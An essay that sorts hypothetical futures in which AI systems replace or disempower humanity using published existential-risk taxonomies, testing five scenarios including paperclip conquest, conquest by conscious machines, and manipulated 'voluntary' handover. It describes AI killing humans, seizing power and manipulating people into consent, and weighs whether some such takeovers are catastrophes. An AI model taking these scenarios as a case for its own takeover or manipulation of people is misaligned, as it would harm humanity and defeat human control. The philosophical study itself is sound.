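# Machine successor civilizations and how to classify them

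## The question and the terms it needs

A machine successor civilization is a civilization of AI systems that persists and expands after humans have died out or lost power. No one knows whether one will ever exist. The idea keeps coming up in writing about the long-term future because many accounts of AI catastrophe also describe what happens afterward. In these accounts, an AI kills or sidelines every human, then builds power plants and factories, launches probes and, given enough time, settles the galaxy.

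Writers disagree about what has happened to civilization in that case. Some say it has ended, because the people it belonged to are gone or no longer matter. Others say it has gone wrong, as a country does when a tyrant seizes it. A third view is that it might have continued with new participants, as it has outlived every past generation of humans.

The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed, published a short guide to existential risk called *Frequently Asked Questions*. The guide describes an existential risk as a threat to the entire future of humanity, and explains that "humanity" here does not mean the species *Homo sapiens*. If humans merged with intelligent machines, or replaced themselves with them, that would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe (roughly, an event that destroys most of what the future could have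 been worth). It might be one if the new beings had a far worse quality of life than humans do. So the disappearance of every human may or may not be an existential catastrophe, depending on what the machines are like. The guide covers only cases where humans replace themselves, and leaves open how to classify cases where machines replace them.

### End states and absorbing states

An end state is a condition that a civilization reaches and then stays in. In *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) judge that civilization is unlikely to stay broadly as it is now into the distant future. If they are right, the present is probably not an end state, which is one reason to ask what it leads to.

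A taxonomy of end states sorts futures by outcome rather than by cause. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts by cause. It covers events in which AI brings about the death of all or almost all humans, and classifies them by whether anyone intended the killing and, if so, whether the intent was that of a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. That scheme is sensible for preventing such events, but it puts a galaxy of paperclip factories and a galaxy of thriving conscious machines in the same category if the same kind of actor did the killing.

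Sorting by end state matters most to people who want to affect the very long run. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* gives three conditions for such an effect: it could easily have failed to occur, it lasts in expectation for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and it changes how valuable one should expect future civilization to be. Giving one name to futures that differ greatly in value makes the third condition harder to assess, so a classification meant to help with it should separate them.

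The word "absorbing" comes from the mathematics of Markov chains, which are models of a system that moves between states with set probabilities. An absorbing state is one that the system can enter but never leave. Suppose a civilization has a fixed chance *p* of leaving its current state each century. The chance that it is still there after *n* centuries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the average stay is 1/*p* centuries. The state is absorbing only if *p* is exactly zero. A state with a one in a thousand chance of ending each century would look permanent to anyone living in it, but its chance of lasting a million years is only about one in 22,000.

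*The lethal reality hypothesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses extinction as an example of an absorbing state, as is standard. It also calls a highly competent "singleton", a single actor that holds all power, "somewhat" absorbing. Strictly speaking, a state is either absorbing or not, but the phrase has a reasonable idea behind it, because *p* can change over time. If a ruling power has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling in its first century, and that chance halves every century afterwards, its chance of ever falling is at most about one in five hundred. Such a state is permanent for most purposes, even though escape is always possible.

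Whether a state is absorbing also depends on how one describes it. "No humans are alive" is plausibly absorbing, unless the machines later recreate humans, and "machines rule the galaxy" might be too. "Machines rule the galaxy and pursue the goals they started with" is narrower, because the machines' goals could change while the other two descriptions stayed true. Much of the disagreement about machine successors concerns this narrower description.

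### Superintelligence, misalignment and arbitrary goals

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms humans in nearly every domain that people care about. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli points out that this definition leaves open whether a superintelligence runs on biological or artificial hardware, and whether it is conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be it. A system could therefore meet the definition, and even design starships and win wars, without being conscious.

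A misaligned AI has goals that its makers did not intend and would not endorse. It need not be hostile. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system might seek resources, continued operation or freedom of action merely because these help it finish a task, and could do great harm in the process. They add that this depends on the system and its constraints, so a capable AI need not behave this way.

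Misalignment is a mismatch between an AI's goals and those of its makers, which doesn't determine whether the AI's goals are good. A tyrant could build a perfectly aligned machine and use it for terrible things, and a misaligned machine could have goals that its makers reject but other people would admire. Many discussions treat "misaligned" and "worthless" as synonyms, which assumes part of the answer.

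The usual reason for thinking that machines could have worthless goals is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states it as the claim that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals can be, meaning the goals that it pursues for their own sake. His examples of such goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating digits of pi forever, and making as many paperclips as physics allows.

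The thesis sounds less strange given that Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never minds pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. One may call this man irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom argues that a machine could likewise be a superb planner while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp objective moral truths, even if such truths exist and would move anyone who fully grasped them.

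Bostrom also limits the thesis. A very simple system might have no room for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis concerns only what is logically possible. It does not establish how likely a real AI is to have any particular goal, or imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist both as theoretical constructions and as physically possible machines.

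Bostrom goes further in one place, saying that an AI with a simple goal such as making paperclips would be easier to create than one with human-like values. He wrote this before developers began training AI on enormous amounts of human writing, and whether it holds for such systems is an empirical question. The orthogonality thesis can't settle it, because the thesis allows for both a paperclip civilization and a civilization of machines with recognizably human concerns.

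### Five test futures

Abstract labels are easier to judge when applied to specific cases. The five futures below are deliberately simplified, and each includes assumptions about facts that nobody could be sure of in reality.

**Future A.** An AI whose goal is worthless to humans, such as making paperclips, kills everyone. It then spreads through space and turns the matter it reaches into paperclips and equipment for making them. Nothing in this future is conscious.

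**Future B.** Conscious machines with an outlook shaped by human culture take the Earth by force and leave no humans alive. They then build a rich civilization, with science, art and attachments to one another.

In **Future C**, humans live on, possibly in comfort, but they have permanently lost all influence over what happens. A machine economy expands around them and out into space.

**Future D.** Humans come to regard certain machines as their descendants and freely hand the world over to them. Humans later die out, and the machines continue.

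**Future E.** A machine civilization expands across many star systems. In time it breaks into lineages with different goals, or it collapses.

Four of these futures roughly match published scenarios. In *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark describes twelve possible aftermaths of advanced AI, which Conn (2017) summarizes in a sentence or so each in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. Future D is close to "Descendants", in which AIs replace humans but give them a graceful exit, so that people view the AIs much as proud parents view a gifted child. Future C resembles "Zookeeper", in which an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. But C does not require the misery, because people might be powerless and content. "Conquerors", in which an AI decides that humans are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources and gets rid of them, covers both A and B. Conn's summary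 does not distinguish the two, because it does not describe what the AI builds afterward or whether it feels anything. No scenario in the summary corresponds to future E.

The futures are mainly useful for comparison. A and B both begin with a massacre but differ in what follows. B and D could end with very similar machines living very similar lives, but they differ in how the machines came to be in charge. Only C includes human survival in its set-up. E can begin as any of the others, so it tests whether a label that seemed right at the start would still be right a million years later.

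### Survival, value and persistence

Words such as "extinction", "dystopia" and "continuation" combine at least three separate questions: who survives, what value the future has, and how long the resulting state lasts.

Even survival, which seems the simplest of the three, has more than one meaning in the literature. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses "extinction doctrine" for the expectation that humanity will probably lose control of superintelligence and then either die out or permanently lose its power. According to Sauchelli, *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) counts humanity as not surviving if it nearly goes extinct or loses its autonomy. On this usage, humanity has not survived in future C, even though billions of people are alive.

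Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three outcomes. Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Irreversible civilizational collapse means that people may be alive but have permanently lost the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilization. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term direction of civilization, along with any realistic way to regain it. The three can overlap, and none implies the next. A large and healthy population might be permanently powerless, while a catastrophe that killed most people could leave survivors with a good chance of recovery. Keeping the categories separate seems better, if only because they can still be combined later.

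Another difficulty is deciding who "we" are. Sauchelli asks what "us" refers to in the claim that AI may kill us all. According to animalism, each of us is a human organism, so no machine without a living body can be one of us, however much it resembles us. According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind or self that continues as long as enough of its memories, character, plans and perhaps consciousness carry on. On this view, whether a machine can be one of us depends on what minds require. If consciousness needs biological tissue, ordinary AI systems are excluded, but if the right functional organization is enough, some of them could be included. Sauchelli does not choose between the theories, but doubts that digital systems can have the kind of consciousness that makes us what we are.

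Even if we knew who would survive, we would not know how much the future is worth. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments from the public debate over AI risk, records seven chains of reasoning, from six speakers, in which AI makes humans obsolete and becomes the successor species. It records another three, from two speakers, in which the end of all consciousness would destroy all value. People in the first group worry about who takes over, while people in the second worry about whether anyone is left to experience anything. Both worries come true in Future A, but only the first does in Future B.

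Questions of value also need a standard of comparison. A machine civilization could contain far more good than the Earth does today and still fall far short of the best future that was open to humanity. Two writers who agree on every fact about such a civilization might disagree about whether it is a triumph or a great loss, because one compares it with an empty universe and the other with that best future.

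Sienicki and Sienicki classify biological extinction as existential because they assume it would also eliminate humanity's prospects for a worthwhile future. They acknowledge that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects would have to define continuity and revise the classification. The assumption about value is easy to miss and harmless for most purposes, but the classification of futures B and D depends entirely on it.

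Persistence is the question most likely to be overlooked, because writers often call an outcome permanent without arguing for it. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that a claim of permanence needs its own evidence. If humans have not regained influence by some date, they may still do so later, and a low estimated chance of recovery describes our uncertainty, not what has happened. Calling future A permanently worthless is also a prediction, namely that an AI and all its copies will keep the same goal across light years and millions of years. Some writers expect this kind of "lock-in", a sharp and lasting fall in uncertainty about which values rule. If they are wrong, future A might be only the first stage of future E, and its value would depend on what the later lineages came to care about.

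## Where the published taxonomies put machine-run futures

The best-known classifications of the long-term future combine survival, value and persistence, even though these can vary independently. Five of these schemes are broad enough to include machine successors. They often differ in how they label a given future from A to E, and sometimes two labels from a single scheme fit the same future.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

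In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) introduced the concept of an existential risk, which he defined as one whose adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He divided such outcomes into four categories, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper.

- In a bang, Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, either by accident or through deliberate destruction.
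- In a crunch, human life continues in some form, but humankind permanently loses its potential to develop into "posthumanity".
- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity comes about, but it is an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises and then evolves, gradually but irrevocably, until the things we value have disappeared or exist only to a minuscule degree of what was achievable.

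He uses "posthumanity" to mean a society of technologically enhanced beings, with much greater intellects and longer lives than ours, that we might one day be able to become.

Misaligned superintelligence appears twice in this scheme. Under bangs, Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence whose makers mistakenly give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind. His example is a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Under shrieks, he lists a "flawed superintelligence", described in one sentence as a badly programmed superintelligence that might take over and carry out its faulty goals.

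He doesn't explain how the two entries differ. Presumably everyone dies in the bang, while some people might survive the shriek. But he defines a bang as the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, not just of humans, and the machine in his example is intelligent, comes from Earth and survives. If the machine counts as life, his example of a bang doesn't meet his definition.

One could reply that a machine is not alive. Tegmark, in *Life 3.0*, defines life as any process that can retain its complexity and replicate, which would cover self-copying paperclip factories, but many people would prefer a narrower, biological definition. Bostrom can't easily use a narrower one, though. Another of his shrieks is a takeover by an "upload", a human mind transferred from a brain to a computer, and he describes the result as a posthuman world. So a mind on a computer can be posthuman in his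 scheme, and presumably it can be Earth-originating intelligent life too. (The comparison isn't perfect, because an upload was once a person and an AI never was.)

A simpler explanation is that he was treating humankind and intelligent life from Earth as equivalent. In the same paper he also describes an existential risk as one in which humankind as a whole is in danger. When the threat is an asteroid or a nuclear war, the choice between the two terms makes little difference, because only humans currently qualify as either. Machine takeover is the unusual case in which humankind can end while intelligent life from Earth continues.

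One of his footnotes suggests a way to resolve the problem. In it, he considers a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely, and concludes that this would be a shriek unless the machine were too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself. (He names "whimper" as the alternative, but he probably meant "crunch", since the footnote belongs to his list of crunches.) So an AI could count as posthumanity even if no human had become it. This fits poorly with his definition of posthumanity as something we might become, but it lets us classify future A consistently as a shriek.

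It matters little whether future A is a bang or a shriek, since both are existential catastrophes. Classification matters much more for future B, in which conscious machines kill everyone and then build a rich civilization. If those machines are a form of posthumanity, B is not a bang. It is a shriek only if their civilization is an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable, and a world of science, art and attachment doesn't seem especially narrow. B could therefore fall outside all four categories, in which case the murder of every living human would not count as an existential catastrophe.

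Bostrom raises the possibility that a desirable posthuman world must contain as many as possible of the people now alive, which would block this result. B would then be a shriek, and so would D if today's people died before they could benefit. He notes that by this standard even a smooth transition in eighty years would probably count as a disaster, because almost everyone now alive would be dead by then. He calls this a profound problem about value and leaves it unresolved. In another footnote he mentions a case much like B, where robots of roughly human ability exterminate humanity in a conventional war. He thinks this extremely unlikely, but the footnote belongs to his list of shrieks, which is slight evidence that he would have classed the case as one.

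The footnote describes a superintelligence that holds humanity back, which is close to future C, where humans live on without influence. C is a shriek if the machines are capable enough to count as posthumanity and create little of value. It is a crunch if they are too limited to count as posthumanity and keep humans from developing further. Future D, the voluntary handover, fits none of the categories if the machines live well and one doesn't require that today's people benefit.

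Future E, the civilization that splits or collapses, looks most like a whimper. Bostrom thinks evolution might erode a posthuman civilization's core values, or a race to colonize space might favour replicators that use all their resources to launch more probes. But a future counts as a whimper only if something valuable is lost, so a version of E that began as a paperclip civilization would not qualify. A civilization that ended only because it had used up all the resources within its reach would not qualify either, since by then it could have achieved a good part of its potential.

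### Technological maturity and flawed realization

Bostrom revised his scheme in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which circulated in 2012 and appeared in a journal in 2013. The new version has four categories based on technological maturity, which is roughly the point at which a civilization's productivity and control over nature are close to the greatest feasible. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never gets there. In flawed realization, it reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irreparably flawed. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

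"Humanity" has the same broad meaning here as in the Future of Humanity Institute guide. A post written for Convergence Analysis, an existential risk research group, quotes Bostrom's explanation that he uses the word to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, because there is no reason to think the biological concept of a species matches what we have reason to value. If our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with us, that need not be a catastrophe.

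Every member of *Homo sapiens* could therefore die without "human extinction" in Bostrom's sense. In future A, humanity would survive as the paperclip AI, reach technological maturity and waste it. That is flawed realization, and Bostrom puts a very similar case there, in which machines that lack consciousness replace biological intelligence. Such a civilization might be enormously wealthy and capable, yet arguably no one in it would matter morally or be able to enjoy the wealth. He calls this subtype "unconsummated realization", meaning a failure to put mature technology to good use. In an earlier passage, quoted on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, he describes the same world as "an uninhabited society".

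The 2002 taxonomy classifies a superintelligence that kills everyone as a bang, while the 2013 taxonomy classifies the unconscious civilization it creates as a flawed realization. The difference comes from whether one counts the machines as surviving intelligent life.

Bostrom looks beyond the species because species membership doesn't track what we have reason to value. That reason supports including beings who have changed their bodies and kept much of what makes human life worthwhile, but it doesn't obviously support including a paperclip maximizer, which has kept none of it. One might therefore accept his reason but understand "humanity" more narrowly, so that future A is human extinction. Still, his example of unconscious machines suggests that he had the broader understanding in mind, since he treats their takeover as a flaw in how humanity realizes its potential.

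Future B is not extinction on the broader understanding, and it is a flawed realization only if the machine civilization falls dismally short of what was possible. Good lives for the machines may not be enough to meet that standard. In future C, the machine economy may reach technological maturity while the humans inside it contribute nothing. If the machines count as part of humanity, the only remaining question is whether their use of technology is flawed. If they don't count, the powerless humans may never reach technological maturity, in which case C is permanent stagnation. Future D need not be a catastrophe.

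Bostrom distinguishes two ways a mature civilization can decline, and both matter for future E. In "ephemeral realization", a subtype of flawed realization, a civilization starts well but has reached maturity in a way that dooms it to degenerate. In subsequent ruination, a civilization has good prospects and later loses them. A machine civilization that was bound to split from its first day would be a case of ephemeral realization, while one that split through later misfortune would be a case of subsequent ruination. In practice it would be very hard to tell which had happened.

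Most of these futures would also be hard to tell apart from a distance. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom considers what might become of humanity if it avoids existential disaster, including the possibility that artificial minds will dominate its more distant future. He describes a sphere of technology centred on Earth and growing in all directions at a significant fraction of the speed of light. What lives and experiences the sphere contains, if any, would depend on its starting conditions and how it develops. Futures A, B and D might all look like this sphere to an astronomer in another galaxy.

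### Ord's categories and new moral agents

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He sorts these catastrophes by what becomes permanent. Extinction leaves a world without humans, and unrecoverable collapse leaves one without civilization. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization remains intact but is stuck in a terrible form, with little or no value.

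Future A seems to fit two of these descriptions, and its classification depends largely on who counts as human. It has no humans, so it looks like extinction. But a paperclip empire with factories, starships and long-range plans might also be a civilization with no value, which would make it a dystopia.

Convergence Analysis quotes Ord at length on this. He focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and argument, and that can look at the world and decide to do what is best. If humanity fails, he writes, the world loses this capacity. But if we "somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents", he says his term "humanity" should include them.

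A misaligned AI might not be a moral agent in this sense. Ord's criterion is responsiveness to moral arguments, so understanding them isn't enough. The AI in future A might predict perfectly which arguments persuade people, and use them to keep its victims calm, without any moral argument ever affecting its own choices. If so, nobody in future A belongs to humanity, even in Ord's extended sense, and extinction is the better label.

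Misaligned machines might still qualify as moral agents, however. The machines in future B do something terrible, but Ord's criterion is a capacity, and people who commit massacres don't usually lose their status as moral agents. A machine that could recognize that its conquest was wrong and change its behaviour accordingly would seem to have that capacity. Ord's wording also doesn't require humans to create the new agents on purpose or approve of them. If the machines in B qualify, humanity survives there by Ord's definition, and B isn't a dystopia either, because their civilization has plenty of value.

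Some cases fall in between. Suppose an AI keeps every promise and will change its plans if someone shows it that it has broken one, but gives no weight to suffering. It responds to some moral reasons and not to others. Ord's remark doesn't settle how responsive an agent has to be, and the answer could decide whether a galaxy run by such AIs counts as humanity's future or its end.

Moral agency is also different from consciousness. A conscious machine might suffer or feel joy, and so matter morally, without being capable of moral thought. An unconscious system might, on some accounts of what this involves, respond to moral reasons but have no welfare of its own. Bostrom's example of a wasted future depends on the absence of consciousness, and Ord's remark depends on the absence of moral agency. Both lead to the same verdict on the simplest version of future A, because its AI has neither consciousness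 nor moral agency.

Ord divides unrecoverable dystopias into undesired, enforced and desired ones, according to whether none, some or most of those living in them want them. The EA Forum entry on dystopia gives Bostrom's unconscious society as an example of a desired dystopia. Such a society could arise if people outsourced more and more activity to AI agents or uploads, and computers turned out to be incapable of consciousness. It could also arise if computers can be conscious but competition eliminates consciousness, because a system that represents its goals explicitly might be more efficient than one that relies on pleasure and pain. The inhabitants might still insist that they were conscious and that their lives were worth living.

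This scenario is close to future D with one fact changed. Everyone consents to the handover and the successors claim to be happy, but they aren't conscious. It could count as extinction under Ord's description because it contains no humans, but the entry treats it as a dystopia.

According to the entry, the label also depends on one's moral theory. A classical utilitarian might call it a dystopia if everyone lived permanently like today's most privileged people, because a world optimized for positive experience would be so much better. Someone mainly concerned with preventing suffering might not consider a galaxy of unconscious machines a catastrophe.

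Future C is the easiest of the five to place in Ord's scheme. He understands humanity's potential as what it can achieve through everyone's combined actions, and in C those actions have no effect on the wider future. If the machines aren't moral agents and create little of value, C is an unrecoverable dystopia, and it would be a desired one if the surviving humans were content. *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from the book in Nautilus, uses two works of fiction to illustrate how an attempt at utopia could go wrong if an AI had only a flawed copy of human values. The result could resemble the shallowness of *Brave New World* or the disempowerment of "With Folded Hands", in which robots protect people so thoroughly that they have nothing left to do. Ord regards these as close to best cases, because the developers would at least have been trying to align the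 system with human values.

In the same extract he compares humans, who can choose their own future, with chimpanzees, who can't. He treats a power-seeking AI as humanity's rival for control of the future, not as a possible new member of humanity. His remark about new moral agents allows for futures B and D, but little in his discussion of AI risk suggests that he expects a misaligned system to qualify.

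Future E is hard to classify early because Ord emphasizes what becomes permanent. If the lineages keep changing, nothing may be permanent except the absence of humans. If the whole civilization falls apart and no one can rebuild it, that is unrecoverable collapse. If the lineages all hate their situation but can't stop competing, it might be an undesired dystopia.

### Trajectories and aftermath scenarios

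Baum and colleagues sort the paths human civilization could take, over the whole period in which it could exist, into four types. On a status quo trajectory, civilization stays broadly as it is. On a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events significantly harm it. On a technological transformation trajectory, radical breakthroughs put it on a fundamentally different course. On an astronomical trajectory, it expands beyond Earth into the accessible parts of the cosmos.

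None of the five test futures is a status quo trajectory. The rest of the classification depends on what "human civilization" includes. If it must contain humans, then A and B are catastrophes that end it, and the expansion into space that follows is not part of its trajectory. If machine successors can continue it, then A is at once a catastrophe, a technological transformation and an astronomical trajectory. The definitions don't seem to rule out such combinations.

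An astronomical trajectory is defined by where civilization goes, so the category includes both a galaxy of paperclips and a galaxy of flourishing people. Someone who knew only that a future was astronomical could not tell whether it was good. Baum and colleagues also separate a trajectory from its value in their conclusions, where they hold that whether to try to change a trajectory depends on both empirical and ethical factors.

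Under this scheme, future C is a technological transformation, and also a catastrophe if losing all influence counts as significant harm to human civilization. It is also astronomical if the expanding machines belong to that civilization, which is again the open question. D is a technological transformation that becomes astronomical if the successors count as part of human civilization and leave Earth. E is an astronomical trajectory, followed by a catastrophe if the civilization collapses, though a peaceful split into lineages might do no harm.

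Tegmark's twelve aftermath scenarios are more like a list of stories than a set of exhaustive categories. Of the three closest to machine succession, "Conquerors" and "Descendants" both end with AI in place of humans, while "Zookeeper" keeps some humans alive. A summary of *Life 3.0* by the consultancy Innovation Vista groups the first two together as extinction with replacement. It puts "Zookeeper" with "Benevolent Dictator" and "Protector God", as scenarios in which a friendly AI chooses to coexist with humans.

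That grouping sorts scenarios mainly by whether humans survive. Sorting them by how the humans feel about their situation gives a different grouping, because the people in "Descendants" are proud of their successors, while those in "Zookeeper" lament their fate. On this measure, "Descendants" looks better than "Zookeeper", even though humans have no future in the first and live on in the second. Neither measure covers what the machines' own lives are like, so futures A and B still both fall under "Conquerors".

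"Descendants" may also not fully match the voluntary handover of future D. According to Conn, the humans feel proud because of how the AIs manage humanity's exit. That pride might be a reasonable response to what the AIs are like, or the AIs might have produced it because proud people are easier to replace. A very persuasive conqueror could make its victims feel like parents. Anyone who thinks consent makes D better than B therefore needs to know where the consent came from.

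Future E may lack a counterpart partly because the book presents the aftermaths in a chapter about the next 10,000 years. A civilization that broke up after a million years would be far outside that range.

### Why the verdicts differ

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in whose fate the definition covers, whether it includes a value judgment, and whether it requires the outcome to be permanent.

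Whether a future counts as extinction depends on whether the definition is about our species, intelligent life in general, or moral agents. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay published by the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), contrasts Bostrom's definition, which concerns Earth-originating intelligent life, with that of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which concerns threats to our species' survival. A, B and D all end in extinction if the definition is about our species. None of them does if it is about Earth-originating intelligent life, because capable machines remain in each. If it is about moral agents, A ends in extinction, but B and D probably don't. Future C isn't extinction on any of these definitions, unless one stretches the word to cover people who are alive but powerless. The philosopher Émile Torres also distinguishes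 kinds of human extinction by whether our species leaves successors.

Convergence Analysis prefers to speak of humanity "or its descendants", partly because another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after we were gone. That species would be Earth-originating intelligent life, but, as Bostrom also observes, its fate would not strictly be part of humanity's future. Machines differ from such a species because humans build them. But that isn't always enough to make something a descendant in any sense we care about, since humans could also make a virus that escaped from a laboratory and killed everyone.

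The choice about value is hard to avoid. According to the IEET essay, the species-based definition has objective criteria, while the definition in terms of intelligent life and its potential is thoroughly normative. Bostrom accepts that we can't tell which scenarios are shrieks unless we know what is desirable. Even his definition of a bang includes a value judgment, since it assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. If it were better not to exist, he writes, extinction by collective choice should not count as an existential disaster. A definition that includes values can separate A from B, but only for people who agree on those values. The schemes of Tegmark and of Baum and colleagues leave values out, so people with different ethical views can use the same labels, but A and B then share a category.

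An existential catastrophe could be defined as the loss of most of the universe's potential for value, rather than the potential of any particular group. In its post, Convergence Analysis considers this definition and rejects it because aliens or some later species might create value without us, so the end of humanity might not count as an existential catastrophe. It instead accepts the opposite oddity, that an existential catastrophe might in theory not be bad at all. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves also examines definitions based on extinction and more purely descriptive ones.

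Finally, Bostrom and Ord both require permanence, at least for outcomes short of extinction. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years as an endurable disaster because humanity could eventually recover. By the same reasoning, a machine tyranny that lasted a million years and then gave way to something wonderful would not be a flawed realization or an unrecoverable dystopia, although no one living under it could have known it would end. Two of Tegmark's scenarios, "1984" and "Gatekeeper", include a permanent block on some or all technological progress, but the summary's descriptions of "Conquerors", "Descendants" and "Zookeeper" don't include permanence. A catastrophe trajectory doesn't require permanence either, only significant harm.

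How soon an outcome can be judged permanent also depends on the choice of subject. A classification based on the survival of our species is nearly settled for future A on the day the last human dies, but one based on how much value the future contains stays open as long as the AI's goals might change. The same event can therefore be a known extinction but only a suspected flawed realization.

In the table, an asterisk marks an entry inferred from a scheme's definitions. Each other entry rests on a case that the source classifies or describes.

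| Future | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, 2013 | Ord | Baum and colleagues | Tegmark, as summarized by Conn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: worthless goal, no consciousness | Bang by his example; shriek by his definitions* | Flawed realization | Extinction* | Catastrophe; also astronomical if machines count* | Conquerors |
| B: conquest by conscious machines | No category, unless today's people must benefit* | No category, unless dismally short of what was possible* | No category if the machines are moral agents; otherwise extinction* | Catastrophe; also astronomical if machines count* | Conquerors |
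| C: powerless humans | Shriek or crunch, if little of value results* | Flawed realization or permanent stagnation, depending on who counts* | Unrecoverable dystopia, if the machines create little of value* | Technological transformation, perhaps also catastrophe* | Zookeeper, if the humans are unhappy* |
| D: voluntary handover | No category if the machines live well* | No category if the machines live well* | No category if the machines are moral agents* | Technological transformation; also astronomical if machines count* | Descendants |
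| E: split or collapse | Whimper, if value is gradually lost* | Flawed realization or subsequent ruination, if value is permanently lost* | Depends on what becomes permanent* | Astronomical if machines count, then catastrophe if it collapses* | No matching scenario* |

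## The case for calling it extinction

Much of the disagreement among the published schemes would disappear if "human" meant a member of *Homo sapiens*. Extinction would then happen when the last one died, whatever the machines did next. The worry is that this settles the matter by definition, so supporters need to explain why the species is the right thing to track, given that a civilization of thriving machines might follow it.

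### Terminal, final and normative extinction

Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, sees no clear agreement among philosophers on what "humanity" means. Émile Torres deals with this by dividing extinction into kinds. Torres's book *Human Extinction* (2023) distinguishes at least six, and *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023) defines the three that matter most for AI.

- Terminal extinction happens if our species dies out forever.
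- Final extinction happens if our species dies out forever and leaves no successors to take its place.
- Normative extinction happens if we do have successors, but they lack something that they ought to have, such as consciousness.

To explain normative extinction, Torres imagines a world exactly like ours, with the same experiments, poems and sports fans, except that no one in it feels anything. Like Bostrom's society of unconscious machines, that world would be worthless to anyone who thinks value requires consciousness.

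Torres applies the terms to an AI that kills everyone and makes paperclips (future A). This is terminal extinction but not final extinction, because the AI is a successor. It is also normative extinction, because this successor does nothing of value. The table extends the definitions to the other test futures.

| Future | Terminal | Final | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: worthless goal, no consciousness | Yes | No | Yes |
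| B: conquest by conscious machines | Yes | No | No, unless successors need more than consciousness and a rich culture |
| C: powerless humans | No | No | No, while humans survive |
| D: voluntary handover | Yes, once the last human dies | No | Only if the machines lack something important |
| E: split or collapse | Yes, if humans are gone | Perhaps, if no machines survive the collapse | Perhaps, if later lineages lose what mattered |

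Future E is hard to classify because the definition of final extinction does not specify how long successors must last. Machines that ruled for a million years and then vanished did replace us for a time. Terminal extinction must also be permanent, so it would not have occurred if the machines later recreated humans.

One argument for the proposal that "extinction", without an adjective, should mean terminal extinction is that most people already use the word this way. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, published a 22-word statement asking the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Torres argues that some notable signatories were really worried about final and normative extinction, and would not especially mind the end of the species if the right successors followed. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025), Torres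 adds that two people can both say they oppose human extinction but want opposite things, since one may hope to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other to replace it. A broad definition is much more likely to mislead in a public statement than in a philosophy paper that states it on the first page, where it does little harm.

Definitions that ignore the species can also give strange results. In the IEET essay, Torres imagines that someone uploads a religious extremist's mind to a computer. Copies of this mind make themselves superintelligent, destroy humanity, colonize the cosmos and live happily ever after. Bostrom's 2002 definition seems to imply that this, like future B, is not an existential catastrophe. Torres calls this the Problem of Bad Extinction. Anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has some reason to want a category that depends on what happens to humans.

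### Why the species might matter for its own sake

The best-known argument that extinction is uniquely bad gives this proposal little support. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because only the deaths of the last 1% would prevent all future people and everything they might achieve. But if machines take over, value could continue after humans die out. In future B, a rich civilization follows the last human death, so Parfit's reason for treating that death as a turning point mostly disappears.

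The same problem affects some other arguments that Torres (2025) collects in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. Some philosophers think extinction would be bad because projects such as a complete scientific theory of the universe would go unfinished, but machines could finish that theory. Hans Jonas feared that the moral universe would vanish with us, but his argument, like Ord's point about moral agents, may not apply to the machines in B.

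A supporter of the species-based label therefore needs a reason that is specifically about humans. Bernard Williams offered one in his essay "The Human Prejudice" (2006). Critics of "speciesism" compare a preference for humans to racism. Williams replied that the fact that someone is human counts as a reason in our ethical life, whether or not humans are important to the universe. In his view, nothing is important to the universe, because things can only be important to someone.

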